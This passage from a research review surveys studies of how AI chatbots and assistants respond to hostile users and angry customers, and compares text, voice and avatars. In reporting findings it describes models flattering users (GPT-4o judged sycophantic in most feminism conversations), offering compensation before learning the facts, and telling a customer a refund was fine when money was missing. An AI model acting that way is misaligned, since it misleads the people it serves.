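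The studies also used "generic" in different senses. On X, a generic reply was a fixed message that ignored the post. In the 2026 study, the model wrote the generic reply after reading the toxic comment. Bär and colleagues called that kind of reply tailored. Extra context could therefore improve a model's replies even if a fixed message still did better than all of them.

Even with the raters, four of the six tailored versions did worse than the basic one, and all four had further training. In the version that combined this training with the conversation and the author's history, 91 percent of replies made no recognizable attempt to moderate the author's behaviour, and 9 percent were toxic. The training examples seem to have taught the model to join the argument.

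### Effects on the audience

A public reply can be useful even if the person it answers ignores it, because other people read it. In *LLM generated responses to mitigate the impact of hate speech*, Podolak, Łukasik and colleagues (2024) tested this on Polish posts attacking Ukrainian refugees. In August and September 2023, they posted 753 replies by GPT-4 from an account that identified itself as a bot, and left 729 similar posts unanswered. The model could draw on 23 news articles and other trusted sources, and a person checked each reply before it was posted.

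The researchers measured how many new likes each hateful post gained per new view over the following six days. Among original posts that gained at least 10 views, this rate was 23 percent lower when the bot had replied (2.7 likes per 100 views, compared with 3.5). Among original posts that gained at least 100 views, the rate was 8 percent lower, and the difference was no longer significant. Hateful posts that were themselves replies showed no significant difference.

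Original posts with at least 10 new views also got about two and a half times as many replies per view from other users when the bot had answered, and even more when the bot's reply included a link. Podolak and colleagues didn't analyse whether those replies were friendly or hostile, or track what the original posters wrote later. Their results suggest that a model's reply can make a little-read hateful post less popular, but don't show that it calmed anyone.

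### Changing the subject

An older experiment reduced abuse within the conversation much more. In *Large-Scale Quantitative Evaluation of Dialogue Agents' Response Strategies against Offensive Users*, Li, Soylu and Manning (2021) report that their best reply to offensive users cut repeat offences from 92 to 43 percent. They ran a social chatbot on Amazon's Alexa devices for three months in 2020. When a user said something offensive, the chatbot gave a scripted reply, and the researchers recorded whether the user offended again in the same conversation.

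| Type of reply | Conversations with another offence |
|---|---|
| Asks "Why did you say that?" | 95% |
| Politely declines to discuss it | 92% |
| Points out that the remark was inappropriate, then changes the subject | 47% |
| Politely declines, then changes the subject | 47% |
| Sympathizes, then changes the subject | 43% |
| Politely declines, uses the person's name, then changes the subject | 41% |

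Nearly all of the reduction came from changing the subject, usually with a question like "So, who's your favorite musician?" The sympathetic wording was only 3.5 points better than politely declining, a difference too small to be reliable given how many comparisons the researchers made. Replies that included the user's name did slightly better still, but the bot could use them only with people who had volunteered their names, and those people may have been better behaved to begin with. *Neural Generation Meets Real People (2020)* also compared such replies and found that using the name and changing the subject worked better than sympathy or confrontation. Using the name backfired when the bot asked why the user had made the remark.

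Changing the subject works partly because it gives the user something easy to answer, such as a question about music. If a bot says only "I'd rather not talk about that", the user can repeat the offensive remark or leave. Users who stopped offending after a change of subject went on talking for about 13 turns on average, while those who got no new topic left almost at once.

These users spoke to Alexa and heard a voice, female by default, so the experiment isn't direct evidence about text. More than half of the offensive remarks were sexual, and many of those users were probably bored or testing the device rather than angry. The nearest comparison in text is between the two waves on Reddit. Conversations there were more hostile when the bot asked people why they had written a comment than when it opened with a broader question. Both experiments suggest that asking for an explanation is a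 poor way to begin, though on Reddit the invitation and the participants also changed between the waves.

Changing the subject is also only an option when the user has no problem to resolve. Asking about a favourite musician won't calm a customer whose refund is late. Li and colleagues add an ethical objection, that a bot that responds to sexual abuse by changing the subject may teach users that such remarks have no consequences. They counted only offences within the same conversation, so they didn't measure how those users spoke to Alexa or anyone else in later conversations.

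## Customer-service chats: evidence from deployed systems

Customer complaints are useful for studying whether people calm down because of kind words or because someone solves their problem. A customer whose refund is late has a problem that a bot could fix, while people who post abuse on social media often don't. Many companies now handle complaints in typed chats. Customers often arrive annoyed but have a reason to stay because they want something from the company. The company keeps the transcript and can record how customers rate the chat, whether they ask for a manager and whether they come back with the same problem.

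### Suggested replies for human agents

Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied an AI assistant that showed human agents suggested replies and links to technical documents but never wrote to customers itself. A large software company introduced it, mainly in the autumn and winter of 2020–21, for agents who gave technical support to small American businesses. The assistant was built on a GPT model, with further training that favoured empathetic replies and the habits of the best agents. Agents could send, edit or ignore a suggestion, and on average they followed 38 percent.

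The data cover about three million chats by 5,172 agents, of whom 1,636 received the assistant. The researchers compared how each agent's results changed after the agent received it with how results changed over the same months among agents without it. That way, they wouldn't attribute the effects of something else, such as a busy tax season, to the assistant.

Managers chose who started first, so they could have picked agents who were already improving. Limited training places helped spread out the start dates, even within teams. The researchers also found productivity gains in two checks that relied less on managers' choices, but those checks didn't cover customers' mood.

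With the assistant, customers' messages scored 0.18 higher on a sentiment scale from −1 to 1, an increase of half a standard deviation. Requests for a manager fell by almost a quarter, from about 6 in every 100 chats to about 4.5. Some of these customers swore or typed in capitals, but the sentiment score is an average over everyone, so it could have risen because furious customers calmed down or because contented ones wrote more warmly.

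It isn't clear what pleased the customers. The agents' own messages already had a very positive average score of 0.89, which rose by only 0.02. A score so close to the maximum could easily miss a gain in empathy, but there is no sign that agents became much friendlier. They may not have solved more problems either, since the 1.3-point rise in the share of resolved chats, from 82 percent, could be due to chance. Satisfaction in customer surveys stayed flat.

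Chats became 3.7 minutes shorter, from an average of 43 minutes, and the agents' English became clearer. Customers who get a clear answer sooner have less time to grow angry, so this is probably part of the explanation, though the researchers didn't test it separately.

### Better ratings, same problems

A randomized trial found a similar gap between how customers felt and whether their problems went away. In *Generative AI in Action*, Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly gave some human agents at Taobao, the main shopping platform of the Chinese company Alibaba, an assistant that diagnosed problems and suggested replies. Customers gave higher ratings to agents who used it, but the assistant barely changed how likely they were to return with the same problem within three days. Here, too, agents answered faster, and customers had to explain less.

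The assistant lowered the ratings of the agents who had been rated highest beforehand, and more of their customers came back for further help. These agents also spent longer away from each chat while handling others, so Ni and colleagues suspect that the tool disrupted working habits that had been effective.

In *Engaging Customers with AI in Online Chats* (2026), Shunyuan Zhang and Das Narayandas came closer to testing the limits of sympathy. They studied 138 agents and more than 250,000 conversations at a company that introduced AI-suggested replies to different agents on different dates. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's summary, *The Fast-Talking AI Chat Agent*, agents' replies became more informative, more focused on solutions and, above all, more empathetic. Customers who wanted to cancel a subscription became notably more positive, but those with repeat complaints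 barely did, because the causes, such as recurring delivery failures, remained.

That comparison is between different kinds of customers, and people who have complained several times may distrust even a good reply. But the result is consistent with sympathy working poorly when the parcel still doesn't arrive.

But when a human agent took over from a chatbot that had failed to help, very fast replies made customers suspect they were still talking to the bot. Slower replies improved their mood. If a language model took over from an older chatbot, customers might also suspect, correctly, that they were still talking to a bot.

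### When the AI talks to the customer

In August 2024, Alibaba tested an AI system that wrote to Taobao customers directly. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment, which covered 680,676 chats. Alibaba randomly assigned 647 workers, not customers, to two groups. The 302 workers in one group supervised the AI on some chats and handled the rest themselves. The other 345 handled all their chats without it.

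The AI handled only standardized problems, which made up about 6 percent of all chats. Many were about payments. It identified the problem, asked follow-up questions and proposed a solution from Alibaba's written procedures. Software checked for signs of frustration and for requests beyond the AI's abilities, and passed the chat to the supervising worker if it detected either. Workers could also step in on their own initiative.

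On these standardized problems, average ratings were 0.41 points lower on a five-point scale in the group with the AI. Repeat contacts within seven days didn't change significantly in the main analysis, though they rose by 2.5 percentage points when the researchers analysed the data by hour instead of by day. Ratings of the chats that workers still handled themselves rose slightly (0.09 points), apparently because workers could give those customers more attention.

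To see where the ratings fell, Wang and colleagues paired each AI-started chat with a similar chat that a worker in the other group had handled from the beginning. The table shows the differences.

| How the AI's chat went | Share of chats | Difference in rating (points) | Difference in repeat contacts (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI finished alone | 35.0% | −0.86 | −0.6, not significant |
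| Software passed it on because the request was too hard | 44.1% | −0.01, not significant | +0.4, not significant |
| Worker stepped in unprompted | 12.3% | −0.52 | −3.2, borderline |
| Software passed it on because the customer was frustrated | 8.6% | −0.93 | +6.0 |

When the AI finished alone, customers were no more likely to come back, but they gave much lower ratings. These chats were about 48 percent shorter. (The paper's figure of 64.6 percent is a difference in logarithms, which overstates the reduction.) Wang and colleagues attribute the lower ratings to the AI's communication style. That is plausible, and it is evidence that customers care about more than getting their problem solved. These chats had gone smoothly enough that nobody stepped in, so customers were less satisfied even in the AI's easiest cases.

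The results for frustrated customers are harder to interpret. The researchers matched chats on the customer's first message, the type of problem and the records of the customer and worker. But they selected the AI's chats because the customer later became frustrated, and many of the matched customers probably never did. Some of the 0.93-point difference would therefore appear even if the AI had done nothing wrong.

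### Before and after a person took over

Wang and colleagues used a language model to score the customer's mood in every round of a chat, from 1 (neutral) to 5 (severely negative), and put all the chats on a common timeline from start to finish. When the software handed over a chat because of frustration, it did so late, after a lot of negative feeling had built up. The other handovers came earlier, when customers' mood was only moderately negative. This difference is partly due to the software's design, because it made the first kind of handover only when it detected frustration.

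One chat in the paper shows how an apology can fail. A customer who had paid 653 received a refund of 598 and asked why. The AI said it was "deeply sorry", then said the refund had gone through without any problem. A worker took over, and the customer asked, "Where is my money?" The worker found an unclaimed service fee and refunded it, and the customer thanked them twice. The scoring model gave the worker 3 out of 3 for the solution and 2 out of 3 for empathy, the mark for general or stock phrases. This was a mild complaint, however, as the customer's mood score never went above 2.

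In the experiment, workers who took over from the AI were about equally empathetic in all three kinds of handover, but they put less effort into helping frustrated customers.

| After the worker took over | Request too hard | Worker stepped in | Customer frustrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy (1 to 3) | 1.73 | 1.69 | 1.71 |
| Asking for information (1 to 3) | 1.57 | 1.60 | 1.47 |
| Offering solutions (1 to 3) | 1.86 | 1.86 | 1.71 |
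| Taking the initiative (0 to 1) | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| Messages from the worker | 10.0 | 9.9 | 8.9 |

Wang and colleagues think that workers gave up on customers who already seemed lost. If so, customers who got the same amount of sympathy but less practical help had worse outcomes. But the study did not assign workers to try harder with some customers than with others, so less help may not have caused the worse outcomes. A furious customer may refuse to answer questions, and a problem with no good solution can both anger the customer and leave the worker with little to offer.

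The researchers recommend stepping in early, and ratings fell less in chats where workers did so unprompted. This advice is sensible, but the evidence is weak because workers may have chosen chats that were easier to rescue. Alibaba could test it by randomly varying the level of frustration at which the software alerts a worker.

### Compensation before the facts

Newer models may still be poor at finding out what went wrong. In *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?*, Ng, Hong and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 2,500 simulated complaints about airlines, hotels, restaurants, shops, and ride-hailing and delivery services, based on real complaints that customers had posted to companies on X. A model playing the customer is given the whole story but reveals it gradually, depending on what the model under test asks and offers. A judge model then gives separate scores from 1 to 5 for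 how the customer was treated, how well the process worked and whether the outcome was fair.

Models often offered money or credit before customers had explained much of their complaint. The table shows how often three of them did so in their first reply, and how much customers had explained, on average, by the first offer.

| Model | Offered compensation in first reply | Share of the story known at first offer |
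|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 92% | 19% |
| GPT-4o mini | 63% | 21% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 31% | 26% |

An early offer can at least end the argument. The simulated customers accepted outcomes from Qwen3-32B and DeepSeek-V4-Pro equally often, about 89 percent of the time on average across the five industries. But Qwen3-32B offered 40 percent more compensation and scored lower on all three kinds of fairness, which a company would miss if it tracked only accepted offers.

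Models were also too passive when customers said little, and they conceded too much when customers were aggressive, much as people concede more to angry opponents in negotiations.

When Ng and colleagues gave the models the customer's full story at the start, scores for all three kinds of fairness rose, and the replies became more empathetic. This makes sense, because a reply can only address details the customer has already given, such as a ruined anniversary dinner. Written procedures for handling complaints also helped, raising GPT-5's average score from 3.45 to 3.92. Its score for how it treated the customer rose most, from 3.17 to 3.86.

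Training on good examples and on comparisons between better and worse replies raised the average score of Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, from 2.95 to 3.58. The share of simulated customers who broke off the conversation fell from 21 to 4 percent, even though the model's average compensation offer fell from $86 to $45.

As in the simulated tests of nonviolent communication, models played the customers and did the scoring, so the benchmark can't show that a real customer would calm down. GPT-5 was the main judge, usually played the customer, and was also one of the models tested. However, its scores agreed well with human raters' scores, and it showed only a slight bias towards its own replies. The lack of human agents for comparison is a bigger gap, because hurried agents may also offer a voucher before they ask what happened.

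### Soothing words or a solved problem?

The most direct comparison comes from *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions* (Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026), which reports an experiment with 58 people, mostly students, none of whom had a complaint. They chatted with versions of Google's Gemini 2.0 about biology, American history, healthy living or relationships. The instructions set each version's competence and warmth to low, medium or high, in all nine combinations. Participants rated their frustration on a seven-point scale.

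Raising the bot's competence from the lowest to the highest level reduced frustration by 2.16 points, while the same change in warmth reduced it by 0.74. The comparison is fairly even, because participants' ratings of competence and warmth changed by similar amounts, 2.97 and 2.83 points. Most of the benefit from competence came from the step between low and medium, so a bot that is already reasonably competent would gain much less from further improvement.

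Another 57 people talked with versions of the bot that differed in two kinds of empathy. Frustration fell when the bot showed that it understood the person's state of mind, but not when it expressed its own feelings in response. If this carries over to complaints, "You've now explained this three times" should work better than "I'm heartbroken to hear that." But the version that showed understanding also seemed more competent, which may be why it was less frustrating.

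Kadambi and colleagues measured frustration that the bot had caused. A person annoyed by a useless answer about biology naturally feels better after getting a useful one, and may have little need for comfort. Warmth might matter more to a customer whose holiday has been cancelled, because the bot didn't cause that anger.

For customers with a real complaint, the evidence suggests that solving the problem matters more than the agent's manner while the problem remains unsolved, and that manner matters more once the solution is the same. Repeat complainers' mood barely improved when agents became more empathetic, while Taobao customers rated the AI poorly even when they were no more likely to come back. This reading is tentative because each result comes from a different company and a different measure. Ratings are also a poor measure of calm, since only 17 percent of the chats in the experiment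 with Alibaba's AI had one, and a calm customer can still give a low rating.

Repeat contacts are also an imperfect sign of an unsolved problem. A customer may give up and not come back, or may return only to check a date. In ordinary chats, helpfulness and politeness also tend to occur together. An agent who understands the case can both solve the problem and say something kind and relevant, and in the experiment by Kadambi and colleagues, more competent bots also seemed warmer.

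A company could separate the two effects without denying anyone a refund. Among angry customers whose refunds it has already approved, it could randomly choose whether the first message gives the payment date, acknowledges the trouble, does both, or only asks the customer to wait a minute. It could then compare the customers' next messages to see which of these lowered their anger, before the rest of the chat affects their mood.

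## Text compared with voice and avatars

In nearly all the conversations described so far, people typed and the model answered in writing. Many models can now speak, and some appear as characters on a screen. To measure what this changes, researchers need to randomly assign people to a text conversation or another form of the same conversation, and few have done so. Experiments with only spoken conversations can show that a talking model changes opinions, but not how much the voice contributed, because they have no typed version for comparison.

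### Four avatars and a text chatbot

Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Whale You Go Green?*, randomly assigned 576 Americans to six groups. People in four groups spoke with an avatar, which combined a still picture with a synthetic voice. The avatars were a beluga whale, the activist Greta Thunberg, the actor Emma Watson and an unnamed woman. People in the fifth group typed to a chatbot, and the sixth group had no conversation. Every conversation was about sustainable shopping and lasted at least five minutes.

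Beforehand and afterwards, participants chose between two equally priced products in each of four categories (snacks, shampoo, soap and fruit). One product in each pair had less packaging, and the score, from 0 to 4, was the number of times a participant chose it. Participants also rated their attitudes to the environment from 1 to 7. The table compares each group with the people who had no conversation. An asterisk marks differences that remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

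| Group | Low-packaging choices | Attitudes | Low-packaging choices two months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beluga whale | +0.49* | +0.36* | +0.66* |
| Greta Thunberg | +0.61* | +0.22 | +0.45 |
| Emma Watson | +0.48* | +0.14 | +0.29 |
| Unnamed woman | +0.40* | +0.06 | +0.26 |
| Text chatbot | 0.00 | −0.05 | −0.05 |

The fairest comparison of text with an avatar is between the chatbot and the unnamed woman, because both had a neutral identity, similar instructions and the same facts. People who spoke with the woman made 0.40 more low-packaging choices than people who typed (uncertainty range 0.10 to 0.67), or about four more per ten people. The two groups' attitudes differed by only 0.11 points, which could be due to chance. That fits the research on political video, in which sound and picture added little to attitude change.

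The whale improved attitudes, but it also said different things from the text chatbot. Its instructions called for first-person descriptions of the changing Arctic, and software classed 55 percent of its passages as personal testimony, compared with 2 percent of the text chatbot's. A typed conversation with the whale might have worked just as well, but the experiment didn't include one.

Even the comparison with the unnamed woman can't show which part of the avatar mattered, because it added a picture and a voice and also required participants to speak instead of type. Speaking alone might have been enough, since someone who has just said aloud that she should buy refills may remember it better a minute later, or feel more pressure to act consistently. The wording may also have differed, because Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the typed replies while the spoken sessions ran on an ElevenLabs platform.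 Credibility doesn't seem to explain the result, as participants gave the woman and the text chatbot the same average credibility rating (4.69 out of 7).

The text chatbot's design made it a weak persuader, which may explain why it had no effect when other typed conversations have shifted political opinions considerably. It could mention the advantage of refill packs once, and otherwise gave figures only when asked. Software labelled 84 percent of its passages as encouraging reflection, and techniques that draw people out without giving them new information have also done poorly in typed political conversations. The unnamed woman had the same limits, so they don't explain her advantage. But the avatars beat a text chatbot that hardly argued, and one that argued with facts might have done as well as they did.

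The choices were also hypothetical, and participants made them minutes after talking about packaging. Compared with people who had no conversation, no group differed significantly in how much of a bonus they pledged to a climate cause, how willing they were to share climate information, or how much they supported climate policy.

The follow-up about two months later can't show how long the effect of one conversation lasts, because only 287 people returned and participants had the chance to repeat their assigned conversation in an extra session before then. The whale was the only avatar with a significant effect on choices, but it didn't do significantly better than the other avatars. Each group had about 48 people, which was enough to reliably detect only differences of about d = 0.58 or larger.

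Other research doesn't consistently favour avatars. Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn cite *Future You* (2026), a project in which people meet an AI version of their future self, and report that its text, voice and avatar versions had similar effects. They also cite a virtual reality experiment in which a visible character gave people a stronger sense of company but didn't reliably lead them to choose healthier snacks.

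### Product advice and debates, spoken or typed

Marketing researchers compared how persuasive text and voice are before current models existed. *Is voice really persuasive?* (2022) examined the question for virtual assistants, and in 2025 researchers still described findings on the question as mixed. The findings may differ because synthetic voices varied in quality.

*Examining the persuasiveness of text and voice agents* (2025) compared text with voice in a test with 212 people and an assistant that recommended a camera. The assistant used text, a standard synthetic voice, or a voice whose emphasis fitted what the listener already knew. People do this without thinking. If a customer has asked about zoom, a salesperson might say "this one has a *ten-times* zoom", stressing the new part. The voice with fitted emphasis gave people a better opinion of the brand than text did, apparently because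 it seemed more human and personal.

This result agrees with the earlier finding that a flat synthetic voice can make a speaker seem less warm than a transcript does. Synthetic speech may have to reach a certain quality before it helps. Current voices may well have passed that point, so the result is mainly of historical interest. Improving someone's opinion of a camera brand is also very different from changing a political belief.

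In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026), Moore, Goodman and colleagues had GPT-5 argue about claims such as "Social media are making people stupid." GPT-5 argued for the claim with people who had rated their agreement at 50 or below out of 100, and against it with everyone else. After four turns, opinions had moved toward the side GPT-5 argued, both among the 32 people who typed and among the 24 who used audio. Both groups moved significantly further than a control group of nine people who had discussed an unrelated topic.

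So GPT-5 can persuade people in both forms, but the experiment is far too small to show which works better. The smallest difference that two groups of this size can reliably detect is

$$d_{\min} = (1.96 + 0.84)\sqrt{\frac{1}{24} + \frac{1}{32}} \approx 2.80 \times 0.27 \approx 0.76$$

The 1.96 keeps the risk of a false alarm at 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives the experiment an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference. The actual difference is probably much smaller. If a voice adds about a tenth of a standard deviation, as the pictures and sound of political videos did, researchers would need almost 1,570 people in each group to have that 80 percent chance.

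The comparison has other weaknesses. Moore and colleagues filled their groups by quota and recruited some groups at different times, so the people who typed may have differed from those who spoke. The audio group also saw a transcript during the conversation, so they could read GPT-5's arguments as well as hear them. Audio sessions were longer too, with a median of about 12 minutes compared with 9 for text.

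### What people reveal when they type

A much larger trial suggests that people may confide more in a chatbot when they type. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 981 people to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice, and asked them to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day over four weeks. A language model scored how much people disclosed of their personal information, thoughts and feelings. Those who typed disclosed the most, and they also shared problems and sought support more often.

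The researchers suggest that typing feels more private because nobody nearby can overhear it. They also suggest that people reading a reply can imagine whatever voice they find most comfortable, much as in Walther's hyperpersonal model of messages between people.

However, ChatGPT also behaved differently in the three groups. The text version kept its default manner, while each voice version had special instructions that changed both what it said and how it sounded. Replies showed empathy 47 percent of the time in text, 43 percent with the engaging voice and 29 percent with the neutral one. A sympathetic reply invites a more personal answer, so people might have opened up because of ChatGPT's wording and not because they were typing. Language models classified the replies from their words, so a kind tone of voice probably didn't count as empathy.

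If typing itself makes people more open, it could help a model deal with a complaint, because the customer would tell it more about the problem. Suler's account of online behaviour also predicts more abuse in text, but Fang and colleagues didn't report whether people insulted ChatGPT more when they typed.

The engaging voice version ignored signs that the user was uncomfortable or needed space in 14 percent of its messages, compared with 3 percent in text. The researchers think this may have happened partly because the voice cut in before people had finished forming their thoughts. This fault could matter a great deal to someone who is angry, since a customer interrupted halfway through a complaint is unlikely to forgive it, even if the voice is warm.

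The first version of the paper, from March 2025, also reported that people who used a voice were less lonely and less dependent on the chatbot at the end of the four weeks. These differences were tiny (0.04 points or less for loneliness, on a scale from 1 to 4), and they appeared after the researchers adjusted for the time people spent with ChatGPT. But the form of the conversation affected that time. People averaged 4.4 minutes a day with text, 5.6 with the neutral voice and 6.2 with the engaging one. When researchers adjust for something the treatment changed, they can lose the benefit of random assignment.

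Hamada and Gu (2026), in *An Experimental Apparatus for Embodied Conversational AI*, warn generally about this kind of adjustment. They also report that the revised version of the trial found no significant effect of text or voice on loneliness or on socialising with real people. The difference in what people disclosed is therefore more interesting than the early claims about loneliness, but it needs to be tested with the same ChatGPT instructions in every group.

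### Opinions after spoken conversations

Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026), in *The AI's Poker Face*, tested spoken conversation on its own. They asked 616 people in the United Kingdom to rate feminism on a scale from 0 (has not gone far enough) to 10 (has gone too far). Most then talked with GPT-4o for about ten minutes. The researchers told the model to hold one of these two views or gave it no position, and they didn't instruct it to persuade anyone. A control group recorded a short statement of their own views, which helped to separate the effect of the model from the effect of putting an opinion into words.

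Compared with the control group, people moved 0.96 points towards "not far enough" when the model was assigned that view, 0.38 points towards "too far" when it was assigned the opposite view, and 0.37 points towards "not far enough" when it was assigned no view. The largest shift is close to a tenth of the scale, similar to the average in the British text experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. But the topics and instructions were different, so we can't conclude that voice and text are equally persuasive. In the voice study, the researchers measured opinions only right after the conversation.

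When the model argued that feminism had not gone far enough, it addressed the reasons of 83 percent of the people who disagreed, compared with only 25 percent when it argued that feminism had gone too far. It also hedged and changed the subject more often when arguing the second view. Frantzi and colleagues think the model's training favours one side of the issue, but they acknowledge that widely accepted arguments for the other side may be scarcer.

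The researchers then examined sycophancy, which here included softening a disagreement until it no longer challenged the person. A second model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, classified 87 to 98 percent of the conversations as sycophantic, depending on the position assigned to GPT-4o. People who had a sycophantic conversation enjoyed it more, felt that GPT-4o agreed with them more and thought it was more persuasive. But their opinions didn't change any more than other participants' did.

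The lack of a link with opinions is less certain than it sounds. Only about 40 of the 452 conversations weren't sycophantic, so the margin of error is about half a point in either direction, which is more than the whole shift towards "too far". Sycophancy also wasn't varied at random, and someone who is friendly from the start may both draw more flattering replies and enjoy the conversation more. Even so, the result is a good reason not to assume that a pleasant conversation is persuasive, or that people can tell whether a model has persuaded them. People found the model about equally persuasive whichever side it took, although it moved them much further in one direction.

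A voice also conveys things about the speaker that text can leave out. In *The Sound of Persuasion*, 4,300 people spoke by phone with AI agents that tried to change their views on a political topic. All the agents had the same instructions, but the researchers randomly gave them a male-sounding or a female-sounding voice. The two kinds of voice were equally persuasive overall, but agents with female-sounding voices did worse when they took positions that conflict with stereotypes about women. Agents with male-sounding voices did not do worse when they took positions that conflict with stereotypes about men.

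A text-only model can avoid this problem if it has no name or picture that suggests a sex. The experiment had no text version, so it can't show whether either voice did better than text. It does show that people may react differently to the same argument in another voice, so the effect of adding a voice may depend on which one is used.

### What changed besides the voice

Speech and typing differ in four ways: tone of voice, facial expression, time to edit and a written record. Most of these experiments changed several of them at once.

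| Experiment | What differed between the groups |
|---|---|
| Avatars and a text chatbot | Tone of voice, a still face, time to edit and probably the written record |
| Camera recommendations | Tone of voice, and between the two voices only the emphasis |
| Four weeks with ChatGPT | Tone of voice, time to edit and the model's instructions |
| GPT-5 in text and audio | Tone of voice and time to edit, with a transcript on screen in both |
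| Spoken conversations about feminism | The model's position, since everyone who met the model spoke with it |
| AI phone calls | Whether the voice sounded male or female |

Researchers have studied tone of voice the most, but sometimes only the model's tone. In the experiment by Moore and colleagues, participants could hear the model, but software turned their own speech into text before GPT-5 received it, so their tone was lost. That probably matters little in a debate about social media, but a model meant to calm people would miss much of what a human agent hears on the phone.

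The avatars' faces couldn't frown or nod. Hamada and Gu have built a tool that researchers could use to test the effect of a moving face separately. It adds an avatar to an ordinary voice service without changing the voice or how the service produces its replies, so researchers can randomly show some people the avatar and others a blank screen. Hamada and Gu haven't yet tested it on users. The avatar's expressions follow the loudness and rhythm of the speech, not its meaning, so it could look happy while the voice apologises for a lost parcel. Researchers would need to fix that before using the tool to study angry people.

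None of these experiments varied only the time to edit or only the written record. Both could be important in a quarrel.

### The missing trial on calming people

None of the studies described here compared text with voice for calming an angry person. Li, Soylu and Manning tested a voice-only chatbot on Alexa, while the bots that talked with abusive Reddit users used only text. The two projects can't be usefully compared because the people and the offences were too different.

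A company that handles complaints could run the trial with the customers suggested earlier for the test of first messages, whose late refunds it has already approved. Before assigning anyone to a group, it would have to check that they can both type and talk at that moment. Otherwise people who can't talk, such as those on a crowded train, would drop out of the spoken conversations, and the remaining groups would no longer be comparable.

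Four groups would separate the effect of hearing a voice from the effect of having to speak:

| | Model answers in writing | Model answers aloud |
|---|---|---|
| Customer types | Ordinary text chat | The customer hears a voice but can still edit |
| Customer speaks | The customer can't edit but hears no voice | Ordinary spoken conversation |

All four groups would need the same model with the same instructions. Half the people in each group, chosen at random, could see a running transcript, which would test the effect of a written record. In a fifth group, the control, customers would wait as long as a typical conversation lasts before getting their refund.

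The model's first reply should use the same words for everyone. If customers rate their anger just before and just after it, any difference in ratings between those who hear the reply and those who read it must come from its form. The conversation could then develop freely, but ratings at the end would also include the effects of later differences in what was said. For example, a customer who hears a calm voice might say something kinder, and the model might then give a warmer answer. Hamada and Gu make the same distinction for avatars and suggest playing everyone the same recording to isolate the effect of the face.

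The researchers couldn't rely on toxicity scores to compare typed and spoken conversations. Typed messages can show anger through capital letters and exclamation marks, while a transcript of speech leaves out the shouting, so the same anger could get different scores. A short on-screen question about how angry the person feels would work for everyone. The company should ask it again at a fixed time, such as 15 minutes after the start, because spoken conversations may last longer and give anger more time to fade. It could also record requests for a manager and any new complaints over the following week.

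To detect a small effect (d = 0.2) reliably, a study would need about 390 people in each of the four main groups, which is a lot for a laboratory but not for a large retailer.

Researchers would also need to decide whether the model in the speaking groups receives only a transcript or the sound itself. Using a transcript would make the comparison with text easier. A model that receives sound might notice rising anger sooner, but it might also mistake a naturally loud person for a furious one. OpenAI's GPT-Live, released in July 2026, can listen and speak at the same time, so a later trial could test whether such a model interrupts angry people less than the older voice versions of ChatGPT seem to have done.

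If a steady voice soothes people, anger should fall most in the two groups of customers who hear the model, whether they type or speak. If time to edit matters more, anger should fall most among those who type. The company should also ask whether customers believe its explanation for the late refund, since a voice might calm them without making the explanation more convincing.
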